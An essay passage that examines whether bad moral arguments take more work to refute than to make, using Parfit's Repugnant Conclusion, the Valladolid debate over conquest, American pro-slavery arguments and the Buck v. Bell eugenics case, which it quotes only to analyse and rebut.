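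In his last work on the subject, Parfit kept "better than" transitive but denied that all comparisons are precise. A career as a doctor might be neither better nor worse than either of two careers as a fairly successful writer, even if one writing career is slightly more successful and therefore better than the other. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive. In a chain of worlds where each has many more people than the last and slightly lower welfare, Parfit could say that neighbouring worlds are imprecisely equal while the first world, A, is better than the last, Z.

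This reply is harder to defend when every link is an equalising step. Parfit compared a world with some people at 101 and a million times as many at 95 with a world in which all of them are at 99. For each person who loses 2 points, a million people gain 4. To stop the chain, he had to say that the second world is not better. He granted that this was implausible in itself, but thought it less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, and said that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. He was therefore rejecting a premise because of where it led, which the stricter standard he had set thirty years earlier did not allow. In a 1984 passage that Rocché quotes in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, Parfit wrote that avoiding the paradox requires a belief about A+ and A that one would hold "without considering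 the rest of the argument".

### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer accepts all the premises and the Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks the feeling against it has several sources unrelated to its truth. People comparing A with Z tend to ask which world they would rather live in, which ignores how many others would get to live. They cannot picture a trillion people much differently from a billion. They also underestimate how small amounts add up. Most people would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick.

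The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that people also misjudge the lives in Z. He thinks most privileged people in rich countries have lives only just worth living, once their bad days are weighed against their good ones. If so, Z would look much like an ordinary prosperous society, and lives in A would be far better than any people have known. Huemer acknowledges that some people find this much more plausible than others do.

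Parfit replied that a person need not be able to picture large numbers to understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better. He also described versions of Z that do not resemble human society. The same reasoning would rank a vast number of lizards basking in the sun above many people living the best possible human lives. It could also favour replacing one excellent human life with an enormously long life that has only the pleasures of a baby. Anyone who thinks the numbers are decisive has to accept these results too.

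### What the impossibility theorems prove

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* distinguishes eight ways of dealing with the problem and notes that theories avoiding the conclusion have tended to imply others equally hard to accept. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has explained this pattern with impossibility theorems. In each, he lists several conditions that a theory of population should meet and proves that no theory can meet them all.

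The mere addition argument gives the simplest such theorem. Arrhenius states it with three conditions. The first is that raising everyone's welfare and adding people with lives worth living makes a population better. The second is that, among populations of the same size, an equal one with higher average welfare is better than an unequal one. The third is that at least one population with excellent lives is better than any population with lives barely worth living. Together with transitivity, these conditions imply that one population is both better and not better than another. At least one of these four assumptions must be false, but the proof gives no reason to reject any particular one.

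Other theorems use weaker conditions, which are harder to reject. They can replace the addition condition with something like the claim that adding enough horrible lives is worse than adding lives worth living. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes the conclusions that theories must then choose among. These include the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions, preferring one population to another of the same size that is happier and more equal, and even preferring one population to another of the same size in which every person is happier.

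The early theorems all assumed that a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so people who accept that conclusion might think the theorems don't apply to them. Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, responded to this objection by proving a theorem without that assumption. The theorem uses a weaker condition, roughly that a theory should not rank a world that combines many people in torment with a vast number whose lives are barely worth living above a world of very good lives. The view that more total welfare is always better, which Huemer thinks his argument supports, violates this condition. It ranks a world with ten billion people at −100 and anything over two trillion people at 1 above world A, which has ten billion people at 100.

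Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement in *Utilitas*, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that implying the conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research in the field. Their reasons differed: some thought the conclusion true, while others were unsure but did not think it would matter much if it were. Tännsjö signed, as did John Broome, who has defended a critical level. The signatories agreed on how much weight one objection deserves, but they did not identify a false premise.

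### A discovery or a mistake

Huemer calls the Repugnant Conclusion one of the few genuine theorems of ethics, while most of his opponents call the argument for it a paradox, though they agree about the logic. Huemer grants that a person can know an argument is wrong without finding the flaw, as people who cannot answer Zeno's arguments against motion still know that things move. But a surprising conclusion can also be a discovery. A calculator can confirm the surprising thickness of the folded paper, but no similar check exists for the value of Z.

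This makes the argument an awkward test of whether misleading moral arguments are easier to produce than to refute. If one of the premises is false, able and disinterested critics have failed for forty years to refute a page of reasoning with every step visible. If all the premises are true, the argument is sound, and they failed because it contains no mistake. Any comparison of the effort on each side must also include Parfit's earlier work, since he had been writing on the ethics of creating people since the 1970s.

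Computers can now check an argument's form. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, translated the claims about A, A+ and B into a formal language and ran a theorem prover on them. The software found a contradiction when the ranking of possible worlds was transitive, and a consistent model when they dropped transitivity. A weaker rule that forbids only circles of strict improvement also avoids the contradiction, but another weaker rule, which allows for differences too small to notice, does not. They left it to philosophers to say whether this makes the Repugnant Conclusion more or less attractive. Such tools can expose formal mistakes that people miss. In 2013 a theorem prover found a previously unnoticed inconsistency in the axioms of Kurt Gödel's version of the ontological argument.

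Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy and AI, suggested in 2026 that AI systems might advance ethics by searching for new proofs of this kind. Known proofs in moral philosophy are often mathematically simple, and the hard part is finding premises that lead to something new. A program can try many sets of premises quickly, and others can check its results. As a trial, Dickens asked the language model Claude for three impossibility proofs. He found one somewhat interesting, a proof that being uncertain between moral theories does not get around Arrhenius's results. In another, the conclusion followed from a definition alone, and the last was a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. A commenter thought even the first result was fairly obvious and noticed that its proof never used one of its axioms.

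Better systems may produce better proofs, but Dickens recognised that a proof would still show only that people must reject a premise or accept the conclusion, not which they should do. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* considers a method that could inform that choice. Researchers would find out which ways of using AI do best on questions with checkable answers, then apply those to philosophical questions. This assumes that whatever finds the truth where people can check it also finds it where they can't, and nobody can test that assumption directly.

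### What counts as success in philosophy

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen proposed a standard for philosophical arguments in *The Problem of Evil* (2006). He imagined two people of the highest intelligence and honesty debating an argument for as long as they want, before an equally capable audience with no opinion on the conclusion. One defends the argument and the other raises every objection. The argument succeeds if the audience ends up accepting the conclusion. It does not have to convert the opponent, since people who already have a view may be unable to give it up. Van Inwagen doubted that any argument for a substantial philosophical claim has met this standard.

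The mere addition argument might well lead listeners who had no feeling either way about Z to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, because each premise seems obvious and nothing would weigh against it. Parfit could object that such listeners lacked the best evidence against the argument, which is the recognition that Z is worse than A. Huemer would call that judgment a bias. The two sides would have to settle this dispute before they could agree on which audience was neutral.

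Philosophical arguments also often fail to convince. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015) that philosophers have not converged much on the large questions of their subject. His main evidence was a 2009 survey that he conducted with David Bourget and that 931 philosophers from leading departments answered. Asked about the main theories of right action, about 26% favoured deontology (which centres on duties), 24% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 18% virtue ethics (which starts from good character). Chalmers contrasted this with the open problems that the mathematician David Hilbert listed in 1900, many of which mathematicians have solved to general satisfaction.

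Chalmers thought that arguments produce less agreement in philosophy because an opponent can usually deny a premise without giving up much. The disagreement usually becomes more sophisticated, with each side knowing exactly what it has to reject. That describes population ethics since 1984 fairly well, except that denying a premise there means giving up a lot. The survey is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it asked about questions famous for being disputed, and questions that philosophers settle often pass to other subjects, as much of physics and logic did. Still, if sound arguments on large questions also fail to win general agreement, forty years of disagreement about Parfit's argument is poor evidence that it contains a mistake.

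## The defence of slavery, from Valladolid to the American South

Philosophers still disagree about whether Parfit's argument contains a mistake, but almost everyone now agrees that the arguments for slavery contained mistakes. This makes it easier to study what it took to answer them. The fullest records come from a formal debate in Spain in 1550 and 1551, and from the books and speeches of American slaveholders in the decades before the Civil War (1861–1865).

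### The disputation at Valladolid

In April 1550, Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, ordered a halt to conquests in the Americas until a panel had advised him on how to carry them out justly. Fourteen theologians and royal councillors met at Valladolid that summer. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a translator of Aristotle and the emperor's official chronicler, argued that Spain could justly make war on the peoples of the Americas to bring them under its rule. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and bishop of Chiapas in southern Mexico, argued that it could not.

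*La controversia entre Las Casas y Sepúlveda en Valladolid, 1550-1551* (Hanke, 1942) lists Sepúlveda's four reasons for war against the Indians. He argued that they had committed grave sins, especially idolatry, and that their rude natures obliged them to serve more refined people such as the Spaniards. He also argued that conquest would spread the Christian faith more quickly, and that war would protect the weak among the Indians from human sacrifice and cannibalism.

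The reason about rude natures came from Aristotle, who wrote that some people are slaves by nature. The argument's premises are that people of weak understanding are natural slaves, that it is good for them to obey the wise, that the wise may use war to force those who refuse, and that the Indians are people of weak understanding. The conclusion is that the Spaniards may make war on the Indians if they refuse to obey. The argument is valid, so a critic has to attack a premise.

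Sepúlveda had already answered some of the likely objections in a dialogue, *Democrates Alter*, which Columbia College's *The New World* excerpts in English. A sceptic named Leopold objects that, according to the lawyers, all people were originally born free. Democrates, who speaks for Sepúlveda, answers that lawyers use "slavery" to mean a condition imposed by force or law, while philosophers use it to mean inferior intelligence together with barbarous customs. This answer uses one word in two senses. Even if a people were slow and uncouth, it would not follow that anyone could rightly conquer them, and calling them "slaves" in the philosopher's sense makes that unsupported step easy to miss.

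Democrates also treats favourable facts about the Indians as evidence against them. The Mexicans had cities, trade and elected kings. He says that the Mexicans' houses and trade prove only that they are not bears or monkeys, and that spiders and birds make things no human can imitate. Because their kings were elected, the Mexicans could have chosen a freer government whenever a king died. They had not, and Democrates concludes that they were born to slavery. He could probably have explained almost any discovery about Mexico in the same way.

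Earlier in the dialogue, Leopold asks whether the principle that the wise should rule means that a foolish prince who inherits the kingdom of Tunis should give it up to a wiser younger brother. Democrates admits that in principle the wisest should always rule, but he compares the case to that of a doctor who leaves a patient in poor health because the cure might kill him. He does not apply this caution to America, where the Spanish imposed their rule by war.

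Las Casas replied that Sepúlveda had misunderstood Aristotle. According to Hanke, Las Casas distinguished three kinds of barbarian: people with strange customs who can still govern themselves, people without a written language, and people who live like wild beasts without laws. He argued that only the last were slaves by nature, and that the Indians were not among them. Danver's *In Defense of the Indians* reproduces a passage in which Las Casas wrote that "long before they had heard the word Spaniard they had properly organized states". Las Casas had spent decades in the Americas, where Sepúlveda had never been.

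In his answer, Las Casas attacked the premise about the Indians but not the premise that some people are slaves by nature. Hanke notes that Las Casas did not use the debate to make a strong case for the natural equality of all people, and that Aristotle never explained how to tell a natural slave from a free man. An attack on that weakness would have been shorter and applied to everyone. Although Las Casas had once remarked that Aristotle was a pagan burning in hell, perhaps he judged that a Spanish panel would listen more readily to a better reading of Aristotle than to a rejection of him. But the same argument could still be used against other peoples. Las Casas had himself once proposed bringing enslaved Africans to America to relieve the Indians, which he later regretted.

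### What it cost to answer Sepúlveda

Hanke confirms that Sepúlveda summarised his book in three hours on the first day, and that Las Casas then spent five days reading aloud, word for word, a Latin treatise of 550 folio pages. Las Casas stopped either because he had reached the end or, as Sepúlveda suggested, because the panel could bear no more. The judges asked Domingo de Soto, a theologian on the panel, to write a summary.

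Sepúlveda and Las Casas differed even more in how long they spent preparing. Sepúlveda wrote *Democrates Alter* in a few days. Las Casas compiled a study of 870 folio pages to show that the Indians met Aristotle's conditions for a good life, which Hanke thinks took him about twenty years. He gave the judges only a summary of it.

A dispute over one phrase shows why some of the replies had to be long. Chapter 20 of Deuteronomy tells the Israelites how to treat conquered cities that are "very far" away. A medieval gloss takes these words to mean "of a different religion", and Sepúlveda used it to argue that religious difference could justify war. In his written replies, translated in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes, 2023), Las Casas went through the rest of the gloss. It treats the whole chapter as an allegory, in which the sword is the word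 of God and the attack on the city is preaching. To answer a point that rested on a few words of the gloss, Las Casas had to explain the entire passage. He also argued from other books of the Bible that the Israelites had attacked the peoples of Canaan because God had specially commanded it, and that they had never gone to war with any other people over idolatry alone.

Glanville and colleagues observe that Las Casas's replies are generally much longer than Sepúlveda's answers. The replies also contain mistakes, such as crediting the emperor Constantine with a law that one of his successors issued, an error Sepúlveda made too. When Sepúlveda cited a letter of Pope Gregory about a war in Africa, Las Casas needed to show that it concerned lands the Church had already held. He explained an obscure word in the letter with what Glanville and colleagues call a strategic guess.

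These figures fit the idea that refuting a bad argument takes more work than making it, but they exaggerate the difference. Sepúlveda could write quickly because he had studied Aristotle since his youth. Las Casas was long-winded on every subject, and some of his best replies were short. He asked whether anyone could wage war without killing, and if not, how many Indians Sepúlveda was prepared to have killed. Experts also did not need five days to reject *Democrates Alter*, since the universities of Salamanca and Alcalá had refused to approve its doctrine before the panel met. Hanke, however, holds Las Casas mainly responsible for their refusal.

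Sepúlveda's claim that war would save people from human sacrifice was harder to answer, because the victims were real. *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, in History Today, quotes Las Casas's argument that even the sacrifice of innocent people, when a community does it for the good of all, is not so contrary to natural reason that everyone must detest it at once. He was defending the Indians as rational and religious people, but his argument probably reassured few Spanish judges. A simpler reply was that a war of conquest would kill far more innocent people than it saved.

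The judges left no known collective verdict. They dispersed after the second session, in 1551, and the Council of the Indies spent years asking them for written opinions. Historians have found only one, by a Dr Anaya, who approved of conquest to spread the faith and end the Indians' sins, provided the captains set a good example. Sepúlveda later claimed that all but one theologian had agreed with him. PBS's *All the World is Human* states that Charles V sided with Las Casas in principle, but Hanke found no such decision. The crown never licensed Sepúlveda's book, which was first printed in 1892, but it authorised new conquests again in 1556. At the second session Sepúlveda did not bother to answer Las Casas's written replies, because he believed the judges had read neither side's written answers. After Las Casas had the replies printed in 1552, Sepúlveda wrote a rebuttal and submitted it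 to the Inquisition as a formal denunciation.

### Slavery as a positive good

American slaveholders of the revolutionary generation, such as Thomas Jefferson, usually called slavery an evil that they did not know how to end. Defences of it became bolder in the 1830s, after Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia and the rise of a movement for immediate abolition. John C. Calhoun of South Carolina gave the best-known of these defences in the United States Senate on 6 February 1837, when he called slavery "a positive good".

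Calhoun's first premise was that in every wealthy and civilised society, one part of the community lives on the labour of another. His second was that where two races of different colour and intellect live together, slavery treats the labouring race better than any other arrangement would, and spares society the conflict between workers and employers. He concluded that slavery was good because it was the best form of something unavoidable. As evidence, he said that the number of slaves was growing quickly, and that a sick or elderly slave, cared for among family and friends, was better off than a pauper in a European poorhouse.

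Calhoun's doubtful premise is that labourers fared better under slavery than they would under any other arrangement. He compared the best treatment of slaves with the worst treatment of free people, and he gave no evidence of what the slaves themselves thought. William Cabell Rives, a slaveholding senator from Virginia who also opposed abolition, rejected Calhoun's conclusion in the same debate and called slavery an evil.

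A later dispute shows how hard it could be to discredit even a false number. The 1840 census seemed to show that insanity was roughly ten times as common among Black people in the free states as in the slave states. Calhoun, by then secretary of state, cited the census to a British diplomat in 1844 as proof that freedom harmed Black people. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts physician, at first accepted and published the figures, but then checked the returns town by town. He found that the census listed more insane Black people than Black inhabitants in many Northern towns. The 133 people it listed as Black and insane in Worcester, Massachusetts, were white patients at the state asylum.

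The American Statistical Association asked Congress to correct the census. Calhoun gave the inquiry to the man who had supervised the original count, who defended his work. There was something close to a ground truth, since anyone could compare the columns, and Jarvis had found and demonstrated the error within two years, after much tedious work. But the officials who could correct the census had reasons to leave it alone.

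### The argument from the Bible

Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister in Virginia, published *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery* in 1841. He argued that God had approved of slavery in the time of Abraham, who owned servants, and had written it into the law of Moses, which let the Israelites buy slaves from neighbouring nations and leave them to their children. He added that Jesus had not forbidden slavery and that the apostles had told slaves to obey their masters. He reasoned that God does not approve of anything sinful in itself, so owning slaves could not be sinful in itself.

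The argument assumes that when the Bible permits or regulates a practice, God approves of it for all time. But the Bible also describes men with several wives and regulates how they should treat them, and Stringfellow's readers did not think a Virginian could marry two women. Las Casas had made the same objection to Sepúlveda, saying that Christians should marvel at some Old Testament deeds rather than imitate them. The argument also assumes that American slavery was the same institution as ancient slavery. Nothing in the laws Stringfellow cited restricts slavery to Africans, so if they justified it in Virginia, they would have justified enslaving white people there too.

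Some of the replies were very old. Stringfellow began with Noah's curse on Canaan, which many writers took as a curse on Africans. Samuel Sewall, a Massachusetts judge, had answered this in *The Selling of Joseph* in 1700 by pointing out that the curse fell on Canaan, whereas Africans were supposed to descend from Canaan's brother Cush. Stringfellow could still begin with the curse 141 years later, which suggests that his readers had either never heard the answer or did not care about it.

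The rest of the biblical argument was harder to defeat. Mark Noll, a historian of American religion, explains why in *The Civil War as a Theological Crisis* (2006). Most American Protestants believed that an ordinary reader could settle a question by looking up the relevant verses. Defenders of slavery could point to such verses, while their opponents had to appeal to the spirit of the whole Bible or to the history of ancient law, which took longer and sounded evasive. A few abolitionists gave a shorter reply, that if the Bible supported slavery, then the Bible was wrong, but this confirmed many believers' suspicion that abolition was an attack on their faith.

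Two Baptist ministers debated slavery in letters that they published together in 1845. Francis Wayland, the president of Brown University, argued that the apostles had taught principles that would destroy slavery over time, without forbidding it outright. Richard Fuller of South Carolina asked why the apostles, who condemned other sins plainly, would have left this one to be inferred. Both men were courteous and accepted the authority of scripture, but neither persuaded the other. Baptists in the South formed a separate convention that year, after a quarrel over whether slaveholders could be missionaries.

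### The comparison with wage workers

George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, attacked free labour in *Sociology for the South* (1854) and *Cannibals All!* (1857). He argued that employers take as much as they can from free workers and owe them nothing when they are sick or old, while a master has to feed, clothe and house his slaves for life. He concluded that workers are better off as slaves, because they need this security more than they need the freedom to starve.

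Fitzhugh had real evidence for the first part of his argument. British official inquiries had found small children hauling coal underground, and he quoted at length from English accounts of such misery. Northern mill owners could not easily dismiss this evidence, and some labour reformers who hated slavery also spoke of "wage slavery". But the suffering of free workers was a reason to improve their conditions, as the British Parliament did in 1847 when it limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours. Fitzhugh's conclusion follows only if unregulated wage labour and slavery are the only options, and if a master's care makes up for his power to whip his workers and sell their children.

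The true part of such an argument makes the false part harder to attack. A critic who admits that mill workers suffer seems to concede half the case, but it would be wrong to deny it. Lincoln did deny it in *Fragment on Slavery*, writing that there was "no permanent class of hired laborers" in the North and that he had been a hired labourer himself twenty-five years earlier. Many workers did rise as he had, but many others spent their lives in mills and on docks, so his answer made the case against slavery depend on a doubtful claim about Northern wages. He gave a better answer in *Fragment of a Speech on Slavery* (Papers of Abraham Lincoln), where he observes that people write volume upon volume to prove slavery a good thing, but that nobody hears of a man who wants to be a slave himself.

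### Lincoln's note on colour, intellect and interest

Lincoln's *Notes Regarding Slavery*, a single handwritten page, applies this idea to the usual justifications for slavery. Lincoln supposes that A can prove he has a right to enslave B, and asks why B could not "snatch the same argument" to prove he has a right to enslave A. If the reason is that A's skin is lighter, A should be a slave to the first person he meets whose skin is lighter than his own. If the reason is that A is more intelligent, he should be a slave to the first person he meets who is more intelligent than he is. If the reason is that slavery serves A's interest, anyone who would profit from enslaving A has the same right.

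This note is usually dated 1 July 1854, a guess by Lincoln's secretaries and biographers, John Nicolay and John Hay. The editors of his papers keep that date because they have no better one, and think he almost certainly wrote the note after Congress passed the Kansas–Nebraska Act, which opened new territories to slavery. Leopold's question about the prince of Tunis had already made the same point about intelligence by the time of Valladolid.

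The note is about 160 words long, far shorter than the books it rebuts. It does not identify which premise is false or require any knowledge of Africa, scripture or economics. It works because the person making the argument does not believe the general rule the argument depends on. This is an early use of the role-reversal test, and it is evidence against the suspicion that refuting takes more work than persuading.

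A determined opponent can still reply. He can say that he means a division between two races, not degrees of lightness. He can also say that white people are more intelligent on average, but then he has to explain why an average should decide the fate of someone cleverer than his master. Or he can accept the result. Fitzhugh did so in principle when he wrote that about nineteen people in twenty have a natural right to be slaves, whatever their colour, though there is no sign that he included himself.

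### Weld's testimony and Douglass's refusal

Theodore Dwight Weld, an abolitionist organiser, disputed the factual claim that masters treated their slaves well. He compiled *American Slavery As It Is* (1839) with his wife, Angelina Grimké, and her sister Sarah. The sisters came from a slaveholding family in South Carolina. The three searched more than 20,000 copies of newspapers, mostly Southern, and collected statements by people who had lived in the South. Weld asked readers to judge this evidence as a jury would.

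The most damaging evidence came from slaveholders, who described their runaways in newspaper advertisements so that strangers could recognise them. They listed brands, missing fingers, whip scars and iron collars. Micajah Ricks of North Carolina wrote that he had burned a woman's face with a hot iron, trying to make the letter M, a few days before she fled with her two children. Defenders of slavery could accuse abolitionists of lying, but these slaveholders had no reason to invent evidence against themselves.

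Weld also answered a list of objections. One, which Calhoun had used, was that slaves could not be badly treated if their numbers were growing. Weld replied that the Israelites had multiplied under their taskmasters in Egypt. The book sold about 100,000 copies in its first year, and Harriet Beecher Stowe drew on it for the novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), which reached many more people. Advertisements showed that owners expected no shame or punishment for such cruelty, which was hard to reconcile with the picture of the kindly master, although the advertisements could not show how common the cruelty was.

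In a speech in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, asked whether he had to prove that a slave is a man, and answered that nobody doubted it. Virginia had seventy-two crimes for which a Black man could be put to death, and only two of them carried the same penalty for a white man. Southern states had laws against teaching slaves to read, though no one made such laws for cattle. A slaveholder who punished a slave for theft had already admitted that the slave was a responsible human being. Douglass said the country needed "scorching irony, not convincing argument".

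This was also an argument, but a short one that used the slaveholders' own laws against them. Douglass saw a danger in giving a longer one, because debating whether he was human would suggest that the question was open and put the burden of proof on him. But ignoring a bad argument does harm when respectable people take it seriously. In the 1850s, several American scientists claimed that the races had separate origins and that Africans were permanently inferior. In 1854 Douglass answered them in a long address at a college in Ohio, making the detailed case he had refused to make two years earlier. He discussed skulls, languages and the portraits of ancient Egyptians.

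### Whether argument decided the matter

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that changing ideas of honour, more than moral arguments, ended duelling, foot-binding in China, and the British slave trade and colonial slavery. He found that people had known the main arguments against each practice long before it ended. British workers, for example, came to feel that slavery insulted everyone who worked with their hands, and they joined the campaign against it in large numbers.

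The history of the Quakers in Pennsylvania supports the first half of this claim. In 1688, four settlers at Germantown wrote a protest against slavery based on the rule that people should treat others, whatever their colour, as they would like to be treated. Their local meeting found the question too weighty to decide and passed it to a higher meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting took no action, and did not ban its members from owning slaves until 1776. Nobody refuted the protest in that time, but many leading Quakers owned slaves.

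But the Quakers also provide evidence that argument can work. They gave up valuable property in slaves without a war, after John Woolman, Anthony Benezet and others had spent decades visiting slaveholders and reasoning with them. Persuasion was slow because it had to overcome self-interest and habit, but it helped that both sides already accepted the rule on which the protest depended.

Historians of Britain have debated the same question. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition succeeded once the sugar colonies had become less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that they were still profitable when Parliament ended the slave trade in 1807, so public opinion may have mattered more. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many people in Britain disliked slavery by 1750 but organised against it only after the American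 Revolution had made the nation's moral reputation a political issue. Manisha Sinha gives the slaves themselves a larger role in *The Slave's Cause* (2016), because their escapes and revolts kept slavery in public debate and gave the movement many of its leaders.

None of these explanations depends on the arguments for slavery having been difficult to refute. In the American South, slavery was more profitable in 1860 than ever, and almost four million people were slaves. It ended because the slave states lost a war. Noll remarks that two generals, Grant and Sherman, finally settled the dispute over the Bible. The case therefore gives limited support to the suspicion that misleading moral arguments are easier to produce than to refute. Some defences, such as the biblical argument and the census figures, did take far more work to refute than to produce. But critics answered others early and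 briefly, and slavery still continued for generations.

### Who could answer

The people with the most relevant knowledge were usually not allowed to take part in the debate. No Indian spoke at Valladolid, where two Spaniards argued before a Spanish panel about whether Indians could reason. Southern courts did not let slaves testify against white people, and by the 1830s several states had made it a crime to teach slaves to read. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office, and the postmaster general let Southern postmasters refuse to deliver such mail. From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives set aside all petitions against slavery without discussing them. Calhoun argued in his 1837 speech that the Senate should refuse to receive such petitions.

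These bans are poor evidence that slaveholders privately knew their arguments were weak, since many of them feared a revolt more than losing a debate. But the bans do make it harder to learn anything from how long the arguments lasted, because many listeners had no access to a reply. Replying put Douglass at risk even in the North. His 1845 autobiography named his owner, and he had to leave for Britain to avoid capture. He returned in 1847, after British supporters had bought his freedom.

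## The case for eugenics and for killing the disabled

Southern slaveholders shut most of their critics out of the debate, but Carrie Buck had a lawyer, a trial and two appeals before the state of Virginia sterilised her in 1927. Her case is the most famous product of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children. The movement grew out of the work of the English scientist Francis Galton in the late nineteenth century, and by the 1920s had followers among doctors, biologists and politicians in many countries. In Germany, a jurist and a psychiatrist went further in 1920, arguing that the law should let doctors kill some disabled people.

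### Soldiers, vaccination and Carrie Buck

A 1924 Virginia law let the head of a state institution sterilise inmates he judged to have a hereditary mental defect, if a board approved. Carrie Buck was an eighteen-year-old inmate of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded. "Feeble-minded" was an official term for a wide range of people, from those with severe disabilities to those who had merely done badly on an intelligence test. Carrie's mother lived in the same institution, and Carrie had recently had a daughter outside marriage. The US Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the order to sterilise Carrie. Justice Holmes's argument for the decision, in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), takes up half a paragraph.

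Holmes argued that the state may call on its best citizens to die in war, so it would be strange if it could not ask for the smaller sacrifice of sterilization from people who "already sap the strength of the State". He added that it was better to prevent such people from having children than to wait and execute their children for crimes or let them starve. The Court had ruled in 1905 that a state could require smallpox vaccination, and Holmes thought the same principle "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". He ended by saying that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

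Holmes compared forced sterilization with military service by the size of the sacrifice and ignored the reasons for it. A country drafts soldiers to meet a danger it cannot meet otherwise, and it chooses them for their fitness, not because it thinks them worthless. If the power to demand lives in war also let a state demand any smaller sacrifice in peacetime, the state could take a kidney from every unemployed man. Holmes also compared sterilization with compulsory vaccination, but vaccination protects the person who receives it as well as the neighbours, and it does no permanent damage. The penalty for refusing it in the 1905 case he cited was a five-dollar fine.

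Holmes's reasoning was not hard to answer, since a critic can make these points in a minute or two. But the decision also depended on the claim that Carrie Buck, her mother and her daughter shared a hereditary defect, and Holmes did not examine that claim. He wrote that, given what the legislature had declared and the trial court had found, the Supreme Court could not deny that grounds for sterilisation existed. Anyone who wanted to dispute the facts had to do so at the trial.

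### A defence lawyer who wanted to lose

Commentators had long suspected that Carrie Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had defended her half-heartedly. Lombardo (1985), in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, found evidence in private letters and the minutes of the Colony's board that Whitehead had meant to lose. He was a boyhood friend of the opposing lawyer, Aubrey Strode, who had drafted the sterilisation law. Whitehead had served on the Colony's board and approved earlier sterilisations, and one of the Colony's buildings was named after him. After he lost in Virginia's highest court in 1925, he and Strode together told the board that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court.

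At the trial in November 1924, Strode called eleven witnesses and Whitehead called none. Seven of Strode's witnesses had never met Carrie or would not give an opinion on her mental condition. Strode also submitted a statement by Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office in New York, who had never examined her. Laughlin relied on information from the Colony's superintendent, Albert Priddy, who described her family as part of a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class".

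He could easily have found witnesses. Carrie had reached the sixth grade, and a year before she left school her teacher had written "very good" beside her conduct and lessons. Her foster parents had asked for her to be committed when she became pregnant. Carrie later said that their nephew had raped her. The evidence against her daughter, Vivian, was a social worker's remark that the seven-month-old was "not quite normal". Vivian later made her school's honour roll, before dying of an infectious disease at eight. Nobody at the trial had called Carrie or her mother an imbecile, a word that the intelligence tests of the time reserved for a lower category than the one Priddy assigned them to.

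Courts and AI debate both rely on two opponents exposing each other's errors, which fails if one of them wants to lose. After the decision caused a public outcry, Whitehead asked the Court to hear the case again. He now disputed the science of heredity and objected that vaccination was nothing like "permanent bodily mutilation". This shows he knew good replies and could state them briefly. The Court refused, and nine days later the Colony's new superintendent, John Bell, sterilised Carrie Buck. The only dissenting judge, Pierce Butler, had given no reasons for his dissent.

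Lombardo spent years in archives exposing the false evidence. He interviewed Carrie Buck in December 1982, a month before she died. By then Virginia had sterilised more than 8,300 people under the law, and the total for the United States was almost 70,000, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*. Most of Lombardo's work went into recovering what a lawyer in 1924 could have learned by talking to his client and her teachers, so it is not a fair measure of the effort needed to refute the argument.

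Lombardo thinks an honest defence might have brought down the law. But it would not necessarily have answered Holmes's argument, because proving that Carrie Buck was not feeble-minded does not prove that the state has no right to sterilise someone who is. Lombardo warns readers not to take his findings as approval of sterilisation in other cases.

### How quickly sterilisation could work

Eugenicists also promised that sterilisation would reduce mental disability in later generations. Most geneticists of the 1910s thought that feeble-mindedness was a recessive condition caused by a single defective gene. People have a recessive condition only if they inherit a defective copy of the gene from each parent. People with one defective copy are healthy carriers, who pass it on to half of their children on average.

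Let q be the proportion of all copies that are defective. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a proportion q² of them have the condition and 2q(1 − q) are carriers. Sterilising everyone who has the condition leaves the carriers and the people with two sound copies to become parents. The proportion of defective copies in the next generation is then

q(1 − q) / [(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)] = q / (1 + q).

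After n generations, starting from q₀, this becomes

qₙ = q₀ / (1 + n·q₀).

If 1 person in 100 has the condition, q₀ is 0.1. For 1 person in 1,000 to have it, q must fall to about 0.032, which takes 22 generations. Progress then becomes even slower:

| People with the condition | Healthy carriers | Generations needed, starting from 1 in 100 | Fall in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 0 | 17.4% |
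| 1 in 1,000 | 6.1% | 22 | 6.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 90 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | 306 | 0.6% |

Sterilising people who have a recessive condition reduces it slowly because carriers, who don't have the condition, aren't sterilised. Carriers have 90% of the defective copies of the gene when 1 person in 100 has the condition, and 99% when 1 in 10,000 has it.

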